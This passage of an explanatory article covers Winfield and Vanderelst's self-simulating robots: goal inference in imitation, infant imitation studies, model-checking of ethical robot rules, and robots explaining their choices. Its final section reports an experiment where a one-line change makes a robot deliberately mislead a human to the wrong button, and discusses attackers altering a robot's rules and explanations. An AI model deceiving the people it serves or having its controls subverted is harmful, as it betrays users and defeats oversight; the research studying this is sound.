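The model also chooses subgoals crudely, adding states at fixed fractions of the demonstration's duration. If a person detours to pick up a key a third of the way through, the halfway state may be on the path after the key. More rounds would bring a selected state closer to the key, but the search stops as soon as the costs match. Winfield and Vanderelst call the method a first approach that suits their robots.

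The constraints, C, are probably the hardest requirement to meet. In the arena, the tracking system located every obstacle. A robot watching a person would have to notice that her hands are full and work out what she could do without them. Winfield and Vanderelst consider planning under another's constraints the most demanding ability in their model. The correspondence problem looks more manageable now, at least for movement, because the humanoid with a learned self-model described in 2026 could reproduce a person's whole-body motions.

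Other researchers also infer goals from the effort an action takes, but they ask what the demonstrator values. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023) describes AGENT, a set of tests based on infant research. In some tests, a program is shown a character accepting or refusing obstacles of different difficulty on the way to an object, and has to infer how much the character wants the object. This approach would suggest that the demonstrator took the detour because they wanted something along the way, which is more informative than a halfway point if the program can identify what they wanted.

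A robot could also learn the connection between behaviour and goals from examples. Winfield cites work by Kim and Lipson, in which one robot used a neural network to learn another's intentions from its behaviour, and the 2018 paper *Machine Theory of Mind*, in which an agent learned to predict others by watching them. Such systems could pick up regularities unrelated to path length. But they need examples to learn from, whereas the cost difference model can work from a single demonstration if the robot already has a suitable planner.

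### Do infants work this way?

Winfield and Vanderelst designed their model mainly for robots, but they also offer it as an explanation of infant behaviour. They account for the hopping mouse by assuming that hopping has a higher cost than sliding, and for the toy house by assuming that the mouse's arrival is salient enough to outweigh the motion. The robot experiments tested only the role of cost, since salience never varied.

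For the lamp, the model needs an odder assumption, that an infant who sees an adult with occupied hands privately plans a head touch as the obvious solution. Otherwise the costs will not match. Winfield and Vanderelst point out that a few infants touch the lamp with their heads without having seen anyone do it. That is weak support, but the rarity of these head touches is not strong evidence against the assumption either, because infants with free hands have little reason to try one.

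Markus Paulus and colleagues proposed a simpler explanation in 2011. Infants who lean forward to touch a lamp with their heads put their hands on the table for support. An adult with free hands does the same, and seeing a posture that matches their own makes the action easier for infants to copy, an effect Paulus and colleagues call motor resonance. In one of their conditions, the adult's hands were occupied but in the supporting position, each resting on a ball on the table, and infants often copied her. Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012), in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation*, replied that other explanations could account for these results.

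In their own reply, Winfield and Vanderelst compare infants of different ages. When the adult's hands were fixed to the table, 12-month-olds ignored the head touch but 9-month-olds did not. If motor resonance were the whole explanation, the older infants would have to be worse at matching movements. More plausibly, they are better at recognising a constraint.

Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants*, suspected that the blanket was distracting the infants. They first reproduced the original effect: 10 of 14 infants copied the adult whose hands were free, and 4 of 14 copied the one whose hands were occupied. Then they had the adult wear the blanket throughout a five-minute play session before the demonstration, to get the infants used to it. Her hands were still occupied during the demonstration, but 11 of 15 infants copied the head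 touch. When red smiley faces were placed beside an adult whose hands were free, 8 of 15 infants copied her, although that reduction was not statistically significant on its own.

Winfield and Vanderelst object that infants also copy selectively when the conditions do not seem to differ in how much attention they attract, and add that the salience term could represent attention. The blanket result is still hard to explain with their model, which predicts little copying because the infants had more time to see that the adult could not use her hands. Winfield and Vanderelst cite the study as evidence that infants copy familiar people more, but the adult played with the infants for five minutes in every condition, and only the infants' familiarity with the blanket differed. Adjusting salience afterwards could make the model fit the result, but they criticise the older reasoning account for that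 kind of flexibility.

Király, Csibra and Gergely (2013), three of the researchers behind the rational account, later criticised it in *Beyond rational imitation*. They argued that it had become unfalsifiable, because both copying and not copying qualified as rational. They proposed that eye contact and speech lead infants to treat a demonstration as teaching. In their experiments, 14-month-olds copied the odd action only after the adult had communicated with them. In their account, infants also learn subgoals: that they must touch the lamp and, if the adult's hands were free, that they should touch it with the head. The cost difference model has no input for whether the demonstrator is addressing the observer, though such an input would probably help a robot learn from a human teacher.

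The basic effect is also less reliable than the early studies suggested. Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues (2017), in *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act*, tested 63 children and found no difference between those who saw the adult's hands (46.2 per cent copied) and those who saw her hands covered by a blanket (45.9 per cent). The adult did not shiver or say that she was cold, so the children may not have understood that her hands were unavailable. But the study with hands fixed to the table found selective copying without any spoken explanation, so infants may need the constraint to be very obvious.

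There is other evidence that infants notice constraints. *Reduced Mu Power in Response to Unusual Actions Is Context-Dependent in 1-Year-Olds* reports that infants' brain activity while watching unusual actions depended on whether the actor's hands were free or restrained. Yasuda, Li and colleagues (2025), in *15-Month-Olds' Understanding of Imitation in Social and Instrumental Contexts*, showed infants simple shapes moving on a screen. When one shape copied another's path across open space, infants looked longer if it later approached a different shape, as if they had expected it to join the one it copied. When the same path led around an obstacle to an object, they showed no such expectation. The infants seem to have checked whether the surroundings explained the path, much as the red NAO did. But they treated an unexplained path as a sign of a social relationship, which has little to do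 with how much effort the path takes.

Winfield and Vanderelst derive three predictions that could help distinguish their model from its rivals. Changing the order of steps in an arbitrary sequence should not affect how much children copy if the total cost stays the same. Children should copy an action whether its cost is lower or higher than that of their own method. Making part of a demonstration more or less noticeable should alter both effects. The prediction about order is the most useful test because it follows from comparing total costs and could easily be false. The prediction about lower-cost actions is less useful because most theories of imitation would expect children to pick up a shortcut, and the one about salience is hard to refute unless experimenters measure salience separately from copying.

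## Whether self-simulation makes a robot predictable and explainable

A robot that simulates its options before acting has, at least briefly, a record of the predicted outcome of each option. In principle, the robot can use that record to predict its own behaviour, engineers can use it to check the robot's decisions, and users can use it to learn why the robot did something. Each of these is possible without the others. The Bristol robots had models of themselves but still behaved in ways that surprised their programmers.

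### Predicting itself and predicting others

In 2018, Winfield sorted the Bristol experiments by how a robot modelled the robots around it. In all of them, the robot simulated itself. When imitating, it also simulated the demonstrator as if it were a copy of itself. In the corridor and Ethical Layer experiments, it predicted the others using a simple rule that they keep going in the same direction unless something blocks them. Philosophers call the view that we predict people by rules "theory theory", and it is the usual rival to the simulation theory of mind. Winfield classes these robots as hybrids because they use both.

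A robot's model of others affects how well it can predict itself, because its next move depends on theirs. When two robots with consequence engines got in each other's way, each had wrongly predicted that the other would continue straight. Each might not have done better by simulating the other as a copy of itself, even though both ran the same engine. The copy would have to predict the first robot, which would require predicting the copy, and so on.

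Winfield's *The pedestrian experiment* (Robohub, 2018) describes simulated trials in which the robots blocked each other between one time in ten and one time in five. In one such trial, each robot turned five times before they got past each other. Winfield could display every action each robot had considered and the paths it had predicted, but he did not yet know what ended the impasse. A full record of each robot's decisions may not explain what happens when the robots interact.

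The robot facing two people in danger was also hard to predict, partly because it kept switching targets. The preprint by Vanderelst and Winfield describes another case from the same kind of experiment. They thought the robot should first stop whoever was closest to danger, but when they made one "human" walk faster than the other, the robot went to the slower one. The Ethical Layer added up the two humans' safety values and chose the single action with the highest total. Stopping the slower human scored better because the robot could do it further from the danger. Stopping one and then the other was not among its options. They had not foreseen this result, and they concluded that such robots need verification.

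### What engineers have verified

Vanderelst and Winfield expected a separate Ethical Layer to be easier to verify and to standardise across robots. Because the layer holds all the data behind each decision, it could produce a report after a failure.

Winfield took part in two verification projects, neither of which had Vanderelst as an author. Both used model checking, in which a program works through every state a system can reach to test whether a stated property always holds.

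In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) rebuilt the e-puck consequence engine in Java, the language their model checker required. The engine first kept the actions with the least bad outcome for humans, then narrowed these to the least bad for the robot. They placed it in a simulated 5 by 5 grid with a hole in the middle. The robot could move to any square in one step, and each of two humans had a 50 per cent chance of stepping towards the hole.

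The model checker proved that the robot always reached its goal. It could not prove that the humans stayed out of the hole, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and a human. It did prove that a human in danger never fell in if the robot had a safe path to them. The first human never fell, but the second had about a 72 per cent probability of falling, because the robot always began by moving to the same far corner. In the physical e-puck experiments, the robot had saved at least one of two humans in about 58 per cent of runs and both in 9 per cent. Dennis and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the crude grid.

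They then tested the engine without any surroundings. They gave it four abstract actions with every possible combination of four harmful outcomes, 65,536 cases in all. It never chose an action that put a human in the hole unless all the other actions did too. The engine therefore applied its priorities correctly, assuming its predictions were right.

Bremner, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, moved the approach to NAO robots and replaced Vanderelst and Winfield's desirability score with a series of comparisons. Of two options, the robot chooses the one that keeps the human further from danger. If both are safe enough for the human, it chooses the one that better fulfils an order, and after that the one that is safer for itself. They argued that a single score makes a decision harder for people to follow and gives a model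 checker too many possible numbers to search. They checked three properties, one for each of Asimov's laws.

| Options compared | Assumption about the comparisons | States searched | Time per property |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | None | 1,192 | 43 to 52 seconds |
| 3 | None | Not completed | Stopped after a week |
| 3 | Always consistent | 1,708,076 | 64 to 76 hours |

"Consistent" here means, for example, that if the first option beats the second and the second beats the third, the first also beats the third. Bremner and colleagues considered three options enough because the robot's planner adds three when a human is in danger. But the robot already has two others, so it compared five in the rescue trials. The proof does not cover five options, though a failure seems unlikely because the rule compares options two at a time.

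Neither project verified the score that Vanderelst and Winfield had published. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) confirms that the 2015 proof was about the earlier e-puck system and involved converting numerical scores into logical rules.

The proofs do not cover the accuracy of the simulation either. Bremner and colleagues accept that nobody can prove a robot will always do the right thing in an unpredictable world, but they say "we can show its actions are taken for the right reasons". In their trials, the simulation misjudged walking times, so the robot reached the human from the side instead of standing in the human's path. It still intercepted the human because it kept replanning. When they added a rule that favoured arriving early, the robot met the human on the path.

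A proof is also only as useful as the property engineers choose to test. The robot that went to the slower human followed its rule exactly, so checking it against that rule would have found nothing wrong. Dennis and colleagues noticed the odd move to the corner because they had also checked their engine in a world that included people. Judging whether the rule itself is good requires a different kind of test. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) describes one proposal by Anderson and colleagues, to compare a machine's choice in a dilemma with an ethicist's.

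### Answering "why did you just do that?"

Vanderelst and Winfield wrote that ethical robots should be able to "choose and justify" their actions. Their preprint proposed an interpretation module that would turn the Ethical Layer's evaluation into an explanation for an untrained user. For example, the robot might tell a woman that it had stopped her from entering room 221 because it considered the room dangerous. They did not build the module, and the published version of the paper leaves it out.

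Writing alone in 2018, Winfield used a thought experiment to describe how a robot might produce such explanations. A consequence engine normally discards its simulated actions after evaluating them, but Winfield suggested that the robot could put them into words. Actions it only simulated would become fictional stories, such as "if I had turned left I would have collided with a wall", and actions it carried out would become historical ones. A second robot of the same type could hear a story, turn it back into an action and run it in its own simulation.

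Winfield applied the idea to a robot caring for an elderly person. The robot has at least a simple model of her, but she may not know how the robot works, or may misunderstand it. If she asks "why did you just do that?", the robot would retrieve its latest actions from memory, rerun them and answer, for instance, that it turned left to avoid bumping into her. If she asks "what would you do if I fell down?", it would simulate that situation and describe what it would do.

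Winfield classes storytelling, like imitation, as simulating the other as a copy of oneself. But a person cannot run the robot's story on the robot's own model, so she is in a weaker position than the second robot and would have to work out how the first one behaves from its answers.

The proposal's best feature is that the robot's answer comes from the simulation that selected the action. A program that made up a plausible reason afterwards might give the same answer whatever the real cause was. To explain a choice properly, the robot must also store the simulations of the actions it rejected. If the robot turned left, replaying that simulation shows that turning left was safe, but only the simulation of going straight on shows why it turned. Bremner and colleagues' robot kept this information in a log they called an "ethical black box", which recorded every option, its measurements and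 the comparisons used to choose between them.

A robot can accurately report why it acted and still be wrong about the world. If a NAO blocked someone who was about to turn away from danger, it would explain that she was heading for danger, because its straight-line model predicted that. Sometimes the person could correct the model. Winfield mentions experiments in which one robot called out "danger!" and another, playing the human, could reply "ok, understood". After that reply, the first robot stopped treating the other as unaware of the danger and did not intervene.

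Constant re-evaluation causes a different problem. The robot that switched between two people could have given a correct reason for approaching one and, a second later, a correct reason for approaching the other. A bystander could not have told from either answer that the robot might keep switching. Re-evaluation also makes the question about a fall harder to answer. The robot could work out its first action with one run of the consequence engine, but to predict a whole rescue it would have to simulate the engine making one choice after another.

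A robot can also explain its real reasons without simulating anything. *WHY* (2017) describes a robot navigator that answers "Why did you do that?" using comments from the software components responsible for the choice. One answer is "I decided to wait because there's not enough room to move forward." Simulation is more useful for questions about things that have not happened. *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (2025), a collection of users' questions, includes "What happens if you drop a piece of clothing?" It also includes a question about how the robot tells clean dishes from dirty ones, which a simulation of the robot's actions would not answer because the simulation starts from what the robot has already recognised.

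*Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) deals with some of what Winfield left open. He has the user ask for an explanation, whereas the robot in this paper offers one when its behaviour is likely to seem odd. It keeps a list of which actions a user expects to come after others, explains any action that doesn't fit the list, and then adds that action. The list can differ between users, because someone who told the robot to clean the kitchen knows why it is going there, but another person in the house may not.

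A robot might also notice when its own model has failed. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026), a review, describes a robot that expects an object to be on its tray and finds it gone. The mismatch starts a search for a cause, perhaps with suggestions from a language model. Such a robot could report that its prediction had been wrong instead of repeating it. Language models can also help put simulations into words, and *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (2025) combines the two. But a language model may add a convincing reason that had nothing to do with the choice. In one comparison, *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) removes the information from the robot's own models to test whether common sense alone can explain what happened.

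Experiments with people are needed to show whether any of this helps users. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025), participants watch a simulated robot fail to make coffee and must work out what someone has changed in its world. The recipes use ingredients such as lava, so participants cannot rely on what they know about coffee. The control group gets a video and four still images. The explanation being tested shows the world state the robot would have expected before a different action. This task tests understanding better than asking people whether they liked an explanation, because an explanation they like can still lead them to the wrong diagnosis.

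### The same predictions with a different score

In "The Dark Side of Ethical Robots", Vanderelst and Winfield showed that you can tell little about a robot's aims from its ability to predict. They imagined a robot called Walter helping someone in a shell game, in which a swindler hides a ball under one of several cups. Two NAO robots played a version with two large buttons marked on the floor, one of them correct. One NAO played the human and headed for one of the buttons without knowing which was correct. The other, which did know, could go to either button, point to either button, or do nothing. Its simulation assumed that the human would go wherever it pointed.

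For each option, the robot predicted where both players would end up. It then used the same formula as the Ethical Layer's safety values to give each player a value, q, which rose with that player's distance from the wrong button. The three versions of the robot differed only in the single line of code that turned these values into a score.

| Version | Score | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | q_human | Pointed to the correct button if the human was heading for the wrong one |
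| Competitive | q_robot | Went to the correct button itself, whatever the human chose |
| Aggressive | −q_human | Pointed to the wrong button if the human was heading for the correct one |

The ethical and aggressive robots did nothing if the human was already heading where they wanted. Both relied on the prediction that the human would follow their advice, so a better model of people would make either more effective. An honest explanation would expose the aggressive robot, because the robot would have to say that it pointed left to make the human lose. But anyone able to change the scoring line could probably change the explanation too.

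Vanderelst and Winfield worried that manufacturers might build in subtle ways of exploiting users, and that users or technicians might choose harmful settings. They considered hacking the most serious risk, because an attacker might change the rules for a whole fleet of driverless cars. They recommended fixing the rules in the code so that users could not adjust them. This is in tension with their preprint on the Ethical Layer, which listed letting different users have different settings as an advantage. Encryption, or a check with a secure server, would make tampering harder but would not stop a determined attacker. They concluded that engineering could not solve the problem and that ethical robots would need regulation and legislation.

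In their 2016 preprint, Vanderelst and Winfield still advocated ethical robots, as long as governments backed the robots' governance with law. In the 2018 version, they express "serious doubts" about putting ethical decision-making into safety-critical robots at all, even with strong governance. They argue that explicit ethics makes a robot unusually vulnerable because a few rules control so much of its behaviour.

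The experiments support the first conclusion better than the second. They show that someone with access to the code can easily reverse a robot's behaviour, but they do not compare this with tampering with an ordinary robot. An attacker who could rewrite a driverless car's scoring rule might do as much damage through its steering or braking. A car without ethical rules would still need to predict human behaviour to drive safely, and an attacker could misuse those predictions too. A short, separate scoring rule is also easier for regulators to check, if they can see the code the robot is actually running.
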